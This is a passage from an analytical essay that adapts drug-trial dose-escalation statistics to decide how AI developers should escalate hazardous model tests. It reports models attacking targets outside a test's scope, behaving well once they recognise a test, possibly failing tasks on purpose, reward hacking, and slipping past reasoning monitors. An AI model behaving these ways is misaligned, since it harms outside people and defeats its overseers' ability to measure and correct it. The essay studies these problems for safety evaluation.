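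The British figures also do not show that the institute's tests were 2,000 times as dangerous as Anthropic's, because the institute deliberately gave every run internet access and counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Some of the institute's runs had faulty instructions that led the model to believe no permitted solution existed. The runs also influenced one another, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left behind.

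The raw rates can show that an event is possible under certain conditions and give a minimum for how often it happened in the runs reviewed. Mythos 5's count of 9 events in 43 runs, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives, is the closest to what an interval rule needs, because one model did similar tasks under similar conditions and staff reviewed every run. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for its rate would be about 11% to 35%. With oncology's 30% target, BOIN would move the model to a more hazardous level after this result. The other five models' 44 runs without an event are weak evidence, because even if they had all come from one model, the upper limit on its rate would be 6.6%.

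### Models that recognise a test

The events above left traces that somebody could eventually find, but a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested causes no harm event during the test, even if it would cause one in real use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives an example, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic had tested earlier models in three invented scenarios that tempted them towards blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In all three, Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the tests at times when it didn't say so, and withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. Testers using an interval rule would have recorded those runs as clean, which would have been worse than having no data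 from them.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and then attacked them. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such actions as important evidence even if the model described the setting as a simulation. Testers who follow this advice may count some events that would not occur in real use, but if they discarded those events, the count would depend on the excuses the model gave.

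The best recent measurements do not show which direction the error runs in. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But that test is also an evaluation, so the result cannot settle the question.

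Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Developers can check some tests against real use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and counted how many replies broke the rules. They estimated, for example, that 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. When they applied the method to an older model with known real rates, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. This is good evidence that the method records most bad replies in ordinary chat, but it does not cover long agent runs on hazardous tasks, where developers have no stock of real cases to replay.

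### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A model might also fail a dangerous task on purpose. Suppose a model can complete 73% of the tasks at some level but deliberately fails half of those. Testers see a failure rate of 63.5%, which is above the de-escalation boundary of 60.3%, so the reversed rule for task difficulty moves them to easier tasks. Without the deliberate failures, the rate would be 27% and the rule would move them to harder tasks.

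The error therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of testing. Testers who miss harm events move to more hazardous conditions, while those who miss successes move to easier tasks. Both errors make the model look safer than it is.

Poor elicitation has the same effect without any intent by the model. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, the first round of testing on GPT-4 Turbo recorded only one in fourteen of the successes that the model could achieve with better tools. Nobody could have known that fraction at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card partly addresses this problem by plotting scores against the amount of reasoning. Readers can see whether a score is still rising at the highest setting, but not how much a new tool would add.

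The same card, published on 9 July 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Twelve days later, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together broken into Hugging Face. The card may be right about Sol alone, because the other model may have done the hardest parts and Hugging Face may not match the targets in the tests. But a developer who used the card's result to choose the conditions for the next test would have underestimated what its models could do together.

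Tests can also miss a behaviour because they leave out the situation that triggers it. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its four incidents. It had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

### What half a record does to the rule

Suppose testers record only half of all harm events. A true rate of 0.42 then appears as

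0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21

With φ = 0.30, the escalation boundary is 0.236. If the true rate is 0.42 and testers see only half of the outcomes in time, they observe a rate of 0.21 and go up, although 0.42 is φ2, the rate at which they should go down. Seeing only half is realistic even in medicine. In trials of the targeted drugs that Lin and Yuan mention, watching only the first cycle would have missed more than half of the severe side effects.

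When half the events are missing, more runs make testers more likely to go up by mistake. At a true rate of 0.42, testers with complete records have a 20% chance of going up by bad luck after nine runs. With half the events missing, the chance is 71%. After 1,000 runs, it is almost zero with complete records and 98% with half the events missing.

If testers record a share w of events, they compare w × p with the boundaries, which is the same as comparing p with the boundaries divided by w.

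| Share of events recorded | Go up if the true rate is at or below | Go down if the true rate is at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.6% | 35.8% |
| 75% | 31.5% | 47.8% |
| 50% | 47.3% | 71.7% |
| 25% | 94.6% | Never |

These figures assume enough runs for the observed rate to settle. If testers record only a quarter of events, the rule will not send them back to an earlier stage, however high the true rate is.

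A low target rate does not make up for unrecorded events. With 2,995 clean runs, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.1% if every event is recorded, but 0.2% if half go unrecorded. Testers would then need 5,990 clean runs to bring the limit back to 0.1%. If a model always recognises the test and behaves well, w is zero and no number of runs is enough.

### Why time-to-event designs do not fix this

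A clean run with incomplete recording has probability 1 − wp, the same expression as for a pending patient, but w behaves differently in the two cases. In a drug trial, w rises with each day of follow-up and reaches 1 when the window closes, because doctors examine the patient throughout and choose the window to capture the relevant side effects. Investigators know how far along each patient is, and a wrong guess about the timing matters less as the trial goes on.

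The time since an AI run ended is a poor guide to whether anyone has found a harm event in it. The run that Anthropic discovered in August had taken place in January. With a 90-day window, testers would have counted it as a quarter of a clean run after three weeks and as a full clean run by the end of April. The longest run in Anthropic's four incidents took about 34 hours of active work, so nothing more was going to happen in any of them while testers waited. Nobody could have predicted from the run itself when someone would look and find the event.

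Waiting helps even less with the other problems. A run in which the model recognised the test will still look clean a year later. An ability that needs a better tool appears only when somebody builds the tool and runs the test again. The limited validity periods that the Frontier Model Forum suggests would prompt testers to retest, but the better tool may not exist by then.

Testers can still use fractions for the part of the delay that they control. If they commit to reviewing every transcript before a decision, a run is pending until it is reviewed and complete afterwards. If they can review only a random tenth, they should base the rule on that tenth and leave out the other runs, because a run that nobody has read cannot be counted as clean.

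Even a full review records only the harm events that reviewers recognise. Testers could estimate what share that is by inserting transcripts of known harm events among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did something similar when it tried new monitors on its first three incidents. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the run caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Two out of three is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The missed incident was also the one that worried Anthropic most, so testers cannot assume that monitors miss serious and minor events equally often. Other monitors, which block actions while the model is running, caught these behaviours reliably.

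Such trials probably overestimate w, because testers can use only events that somebody has already found. A developer with no better figure could choose a deliberately low w and divide the observed rate by it before applying the boundaries. This correction has no effect when no events are observed, because the rate stays at zero. The developer then has to use the low w when setting the number of clean runs required.

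## Changes of model version between test levels

Testers who correct for missed events still assume that every run they count came from the same model. Phase I investigators can safely make the equivalent assumption because every patient gets the same drug. An AI developer may change the model several times between the first test level and the last, and must then decide how much weight to give the earlier results.

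### What counts as a new version

A model version is one fixed combination of weights, safeguards, tools and settings under test, and any of these can change partway through a series of tests. Training keeps altering the weights, and developers save copies called checkpoints. They may fine-tune a checkpoint, for instance to remove its refusals. Safeguards can change while the weights stay the same. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Standing instructions can also affect behavior. Sol overstepped its users' wishes more noticeably when those instructions stressed persistence.

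Another setting is the computing power a model may use on each answer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

Whether a change matters depends on which event testers count. A new filter doesn't affect success events if testers switch all filters off, but it could prevent most harm events. New weights can affect both, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI found that in simulated internal coding work, Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. But in AISI's cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat less often, in 12% of samples compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Testers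 should therefore record ability and behaviour separately, and check which record each change affects.

### Tests on a version that nobody released

The UK AI Security Institute's first published results for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint. The institute later received a newer checkpoint and repeated its two long attack simulations on it.

| Simulation | Early checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
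|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a corporate network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 |

AISI concludes that later iterations of one model can change AISI's estimates of what leading models can do, even without a new release. The two simulations alone are weak evidence for this. If the checkpoints were equally capable and each had ten attempts, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time on the 32-step attack and 11% of the time on Cooling Tower.

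Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early checkpoint, which Anthropic did not release, was close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Their claim fits the early checkpoint, and Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to tests on that version.

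The difference between the checkpoints is large enough to change a decision. Under the reversed rule for task difficulty, with a 50% target for failures, testers move to easier tasks if they use the early checkpoint, which fails the 32-step attack 70% of the time. They stay at the same difficulty if they use the newer checkpoint, because its 40% failure rate is just inside the interval.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 contains a less informative case. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals. The card gives the scores of the strongest configurations, such as 53.5% on a virology test, but does not compare the two checkpoints with each other or with the released model. The best score is useful for estimating what an attacker might achieve, but a tester using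 an interval rule needs the counts for each version.

Behaviour can also change between checkpoints. OpenAI monitored how often Sol's written reasoning included remarks about how it would be graded or monitored. On some test suites, these remarks became much less common during training. OpenAI cautions that such reasoning may not stay visible, so a later checkpoint with fewer such remarks is not necessarily less aware of being tested.

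Even a released model's name may not identify a single version. For comparisons in the card, OpenAI retested recent snapshots of its older models, and it warns that the scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Retesting the old version alongside the new one is good practice because it separates changes in the model from changes in the test.

### How drug trials reuse old results

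Oncologists face a milder form of this problem when they extend a drug to a new group of patients. They may run a bridging trial, a phase I trial that uses data from one group to plan dosing in another, such as from adults to children or from one ethnic group to another. They can also use data from trials of similar drugs in the same class, which is closer to the AI case because the product itself has changed.

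*Incorporating historical information and real-world evidence to improve phase I clinical trials* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents iBOIN, a version of BOIN for this purpose. For each dose, investigators state the DLT rate they expect and how many patients' worth of evidence that expectation represents. iBOIN converts these into unequal prior probabilities for BOIN's three rates. The boundaries then vary with the dose and the number of patients, but investigators can still tabulate them in advance.

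Suppose the target is 30%, and investigators expect a DLT rate of 10% at the lowest dose and give that expectation the weight of three patients' data. After three real patients, λe is 0.39 instead of 0.236, so one DLT among the three leads to a higher dose instead of the same one. λe falls to 0.29 after nine patients and keeps approaching 0.236 as real results accumulate.

Zhou and colleagues simulated trials with five doses and 30 patients. How much the old information helped depended on how accurate it was:

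- When it pointed to the right dose, iBOIN found the MTD about 8 percentage points more often than BOIN, on average over 2,000 random scenarios.
- When it was wrong by one dose level, iBOIN still did about 5 points better.
- When it pointed two levels too low and the true MTD was the highest dose, iBOIN did worse than BOIN, because the trial often ran out of patients before the new results could outweigh the old ones.

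In a scenario where the old information pointed two levels too high, iBOIN found the right dose about as often as BOIN. This is encouraging because errors in that direction are the dangerous ones in hazardous tests, but the result depends on giving the old information little weight. For a trial of this size, Zhou and colleagues recommend a prior equivalent to only two or three patients per dose. An AI tester with a thousand old runs could easily give them far more weight than that. Zhou and colleagues also advise investigators to ignore old information that is likely to be badly wrong.

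AI developers already do some informal bridging. After Sol failed to produce working attacks of critical severity on well-protected software, OpenAI applied the result to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse on cheaper tests. This is reasonable if the models rank in the same order on the hard test as on the cheaper ones. But rankings do vary between tests. Terra outscored Sol on one set of biology questions, although OpenAI thinks that test may have become too easy to separate strong models. OpenAI was also inferring from a stronger model to weaker ones, whereas a new version is usually stronger than the one before it.

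### Giving old results a weight

The power prior is a more general way to reuse old data. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines it as the likelihood of the old data raised to a power between 0 and 1, multiplied by whatever prior the investigators held before they saw any data. With w for the power, p for the event rate and D₀ for the old data:

prior for p ∝ (likelihood of D₀ given p)^w × initial prior for p

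Here w is the weight of the old results, which differs from its meaning in the formulas for late side effects and unrecorded events. A weight of 0 discards the old data, and a weight of 1 treats them like new data. For yes-or-no outcomes, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that applying the weight means multiplying the old counts by w. Thirty old runs with a weight of 0.1 therefore count as three.

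The method fits BOIN easily. If the old version had m₀ events in n₀ runs and the new one has m events in n runs, the combined likelihood is

p^(m + w·m₀) × (1 − p)^[(n − m) + w(n₀ − m₀)]

This has the same form as the likelihood behind BOIN's boundaries. Testers can therefore leave λe and λd alone and compare them with the pooled rate:

(m + w·m₀) / (n + w·n₀)

Suppose the old version had no harm events in 30 runs at some test level, and the new version has had one in three runs. With a target rate of 30%, the weight given to the old version's runs determines whether testing moves up a level or stays at this one.

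| Weight w | Old runs count as | Pooled rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% | Stay |
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 23.8% | Stay |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 22.2% | Go up |
| 0.1 | 3 | 16.7% | Go up |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5.6% | Go up |
| 1 | 30 | 3.0% | Go up |

The decision changes at a weight of about 0.04, where the old runs together count as little more than one run. A tester who thinks the old version is only 5% relevant would still move the new version to more hazardous conditions.

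Worse results from the new version take more weight to override, but not very much more.

| Harm events in three new runs | Decision without old data | Go up if w is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 0.04 |
| 2 | Go down | 0.18 |
| 3 | Go down and drop the level | 0.32 |

With a weight of one half, testers following the pooled rule would move up a level even if the new version had caused harm in all three of its runs. Zhou and colleagues include a partial safeguard in iBOIN. The rule for dropping a dose ignores the old information, so a mistaken prior cannot keep a toxic dose in the trial. Applied here, that safeguard would close the level after three events in three runs, but not after two in three, which is too little evidence to drop a level.

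### Borrowing or starting again

Borrowing runs from the old version reduces the number of new runs needed, but it is useful only if the two versions have similar event rates. If the new version's ability or behaviour has jumped, the old runs hide the jump, and the possibility of a jump is the main reason to test the new version.

Suppose the new version's true harm rate is 42%, the rate at which testers using BOIN should go down a level. If they give the old version's 30 clean runs full weight, and harm occurs in exactly 42% of the new version's runs, the pooled rate stays low enough for going up until the new version has had about 39 runs. It becomes high enough for going down only after about 175. At a weight of 0.1, these numbers fall to about 4 and 18.

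*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* identifies the choice of weight as the main criticism of the power prior. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), how much to borrow has been an open question since statisticians introduced the method. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes one response, which is to give the weight w its own probability distribution. This distribution shifts towards 0 when old and new results disagree.

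This works for an obvious jump but not for a moderate one. Suppose testers start out treating every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and every harm rate as equally likely before the old data. After three harm events in three new runs, the average weight falls from 0.50 to 0.08, and the old data hardly matter. After one event in three, it falls only to 0.38, far above the 0.04 at which the decision changes. Three runs are too few to show a moderate difference between the versions. Testers would need more new runs before they could trust the weight, and with those runs they would need the old data less.

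Starting again after every version change has practical drawbacks. For a target of one in 1,000, each restart would require another 2,995 clean runs, or about 300 billion tokens if each run used the full token limit AISI set for its attack simulations. A developer who had to repeat this after every small update would probably fall behind, cut the tests short, or stop describing small updates as new versions. Human uplift studies are even harder to repeat because they need new participants each time.

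Anthropic has faced a trade-off between how often it tests and how well. Its first safety policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log that it finished one round three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This supports the practical objection, though the evidence comes from a company explaining why it relaxed its own rule.

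A reasonable compromise is to carry over only the old version's results that call for caution. If the old version completed a dangerous task, testers can presume that the new one can too, unless they have evidence otherwise. Harm events from the old version can likewise count as a reason to stay at the current test level or go down. The old version's failed attempts at dangerous tasks and its clean runs should not count as evidence that the new version is safe. This rule disadvantages a developer who has really fixed a problem, because the old record counts against the new version until it has enough clean runs of its own. That seems acceptable for hazardous tests. If tests are easy to run in a sealed environment, testers can simply repeat them all on the new version.

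### When developers test again

METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of developers' safety policies. The three policies below set out when a model has changed enough, or enough time has passed, to require a new assessment, but none of them gives old results a numerical weight.

| Developer and date | What triggers a new assessment | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
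| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold growth in effective compute | Six months of improvements after training |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or an internal one with significantly greater risks | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | None stated |
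| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First external release, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None stated |

Effective compute combines growth in training computation with gains in efficiency, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. Staff could calculate Anthropic's old trigger before running any tests, but the same increase in compute can produce very different gains in dangerous abilities. A fixed time interval has a similar weakness. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete grows 1.7-fold in six months. In February 2026, it estimated 2.4-fold.

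Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the numerical threshold with a judgement. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the risks are significantly greater. The regular Risk Reports cover its public models and some internal ones together. These rules set deadlines for publishing an analysis, so staff may test more often than the policy requires. The new wording can cover a jump in capability that a compute threshold would miss, but it does not define "significantly", so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has applied it correctly.

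OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs tests that can keep up. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated evaluations with preset warning scores on every covered model. Slower expert studies, such as laboratory work with human participants, provide further evidence when the company's safety advisory group asks for them.

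This division of labour suits frequent version changes better than a fixed interval does, but its coverage is partly circular. The framework covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if their capability has risen unexpectedly, but a developer finds that out by testing them. OpenAI also presumes that models it fine-tunes or distils from one below its "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

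In an earlier framework, Google DeepMind set alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Each result was therefore valid only for a limited period. Anthropic once tried to limit its results in a similar way, by testing for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, but found that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

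Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model require one if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower "tracked capability levels" to detect less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, supports the new levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's use of the word "significantly".

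All three developers therefore need a way to notice with little effort that a version has changed. An automated test can do this only if models can still score higher on it. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to their maximum scores, which hid a large difference in ability. The test also needs about 42 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. AISI's ten attempts per simulation are too few for that.

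## How developers decide now, and a revised rule worked through

Developers can use automated tests to detect that a model has changed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't decide what to do next from a test score alone. All three describe dangerous levels of capability in advance, and their staff and leaders then judge whether a model has reached one and whether work on it should continue.

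### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

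OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. Staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold by weighing all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. A result above one of OpenAI's preset warning scores is not decisive on its own.

OpenAI first faced this decision in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. That wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. OpenAI considered whether the results were good enough to exclude the danger, whereas a tester who compares an observed rate with a boundary checks whether the results look bad.

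OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, had already led to other pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared each type of work separately. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff collected evidence from smaller ones. Starting small and moving up when the results are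 good resembles dose escalation, but OpenAI did not announce what result would have kept the large run on hold.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so they built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser.

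According to the same announcement, Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller ones. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Part of the case for release was a behavioural test in which OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and placed other systems within reach that they could attack instead. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent tests. No attempts in 30 tests would put the upper limit on the attempt rate at 9.5%, while none in 300 would put it at 1%.

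### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy relied on preset evaluations, but the company dropped this requirement in October 2024. It argued that preset tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now sets out its evidence, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

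One of Anthropic's thresholds does contain numbers. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also count if automation plausibly caused much of it. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits it has been hard to apply. BOIN is easier to apply because its users only have to count side effects.

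Google DeepMind describes its critical capability levels in words. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, a model that reaches one of the lower alert thresholds gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If staff decide that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is reasonable when a test has become too easy to be informative, but a trial's de-escalation boundary would not constrain investigators who could move it after crossing it. Google DeepMind also accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

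Google DeepMind may continue developing and testing a model that reaches its critical level for cyberattacks. The company must protect the model's weights adequately, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. None of these policies gives a rate of harm events that would end a series of tests.

### The pauses of 2026

Investigators in a drug trial can give the next patients a lower dose, or drop a dose for the rest of the trial. A regulator can also impose a clinical hold, which suspends all or part of the trial until the regulator is satisfied that it can safely resume. Several decisions in 2026 resembled a dose reduction or a hold.

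| Decision in 2026 | Closest equivalent in a trial | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic returned a training run to a checkpoint from three days earlier | Step down | Anthropic could undo the training, but a doctor cannot undo a dose |
| July: Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations | Clinical hold | The company imposed it on itself |
| August: OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Partial clinical hold | The reason was the model's ability, not a harm event |
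| October: Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Step down | It applied to every model at once |

In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. Staff went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks.

The July decision was much faster than the discovery that led to it. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, although the earliest incident it found dated from April. It restarted its internal cyber evaluations after adding a monitor that blocks attempts to escape and moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Before outside testers could resume work on unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic asked them to commit to these practices:

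- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- The model first looks for ways out of the test environment, under close supervision.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits.

These five precautions are sensible, and several address faults that contributed to the incidents, but all of them concern the test setup. Anthropic had concluded that the models' recklessness was also to blame, and none of the precautions requires evidence that a model has become less reckless. A drug trial would have a similar gap if it resumed with better-equipped wards but the same drug at the same dose.

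OpenAI came closer to testing the model itself. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to undergo an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use.

Anthropic narrowed its test conditions again in October, after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) says the company also planned to strengthen monitoring and report more often on how its models behave. The false murder tip dated from July, so it does not show that the newer precautions failed.

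Nothing in this series resembles permanently closing a test level, as a drug trial might permanently drop a dose. One reason may be that a developer can make a test level safer by building a better barrier around it, while doctors cannot make 100 mg of a drug less toxic. Closing a level permanently would therefore make sense only for a particular model version under particular conditions.

OpenAI has also adopted a strict rule for individual alerts. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the stopping rule in the vaccine trials that stop after one serious reaction, this rule depends on a single event rather than a rate. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

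### Who decides

Large drug trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Many phase I trials rely instead on a committee of investigators and company staff. In both cases, the regulator can halt the trial.

| | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision |
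| Anthropic | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust must approve in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed "governance function" | The framework names nobody |
| Large drug trial | Monitoring board | The company running the trial | The regulator can impose a hold |

OpenAI's advisory group is the nearest equivalent to a monitoring board, but it is internal. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

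Outsiders have mostly become involved after the event. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review their incidents. Such a review can find mistakes that a company missed, but a monitoring board sees results early enough to prevent the next mistake. The US government learned of Astra's delay because OpenAI chose to mention it, according to the White House official quoted by Axios.

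### Judgement or commitments made in advance

Astra supports the case for judgement. A rule based on ExploitBench would have relied on a test on which the model scored 100% and may have seen some of the material. OpenAI needed experts and a new set of flaws to find out what the model could do. Anthropic's testing every three months led to rushed work, which shows that a precise rule can also make the evidence worse.

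A second argument concerns incentives. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund examine the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive measures or a pause. The company also argued that stopping alone would let less careful competitors take the lead.

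Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy contained a clause that let it continue if competitors had weaker safeguards. They conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. But they report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the change, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

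A company's promise to pause is a credible signal, because breaking it damages the company's reputation. Williams and Freund think a report that admits unacceptable risk but defends release anyway would not have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence that commitments work. The company declared a model potentially Critical under a framework it had published more than a year earlier, even though this was costly. However, OpenAI also decided which work had to stop and which safeguards were sufficient. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that a model was Critical.

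Competition weakens all three companies' commitments. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. A cancer trial would not accept more side effects because another hospital had a more toxic drug. But a hospital's restraint protects its own patients, while a developer's restraint may protect nobody if a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

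Developers have the strongest case for relying on judgement when they choose tests and interpret an unfamiliar ability. The case is much weaker for deciding how many clean runs are enough, or whether to stop after a model attacks a stranger's computer. Developers can answer those questions before they see any results, when they have less reason to choose the convenient answer. They could also let staff use judgement to stop when the rule allows them to go on, but not to go on when it requires them to stop.

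### A revised rule for three hazard levels

The rule below illustrates what such a commitment could look like. No developer uses it, nobody has tested it in simulations, and its numerical limits are arbitrary. A harm event is any attempt by the model to reach a person or system outside the test's scope, whether or not it succeeds and whatever reason the model outputs for it.

| Level | Conditions | To move up, testers must show a harm rate below |
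|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sealed environment | 5% |
| 2 | Simulated company network with simulated staff | 1% |
| 3 | Live access to a short list of websites | There is no higher level |

The testers follow five steps:

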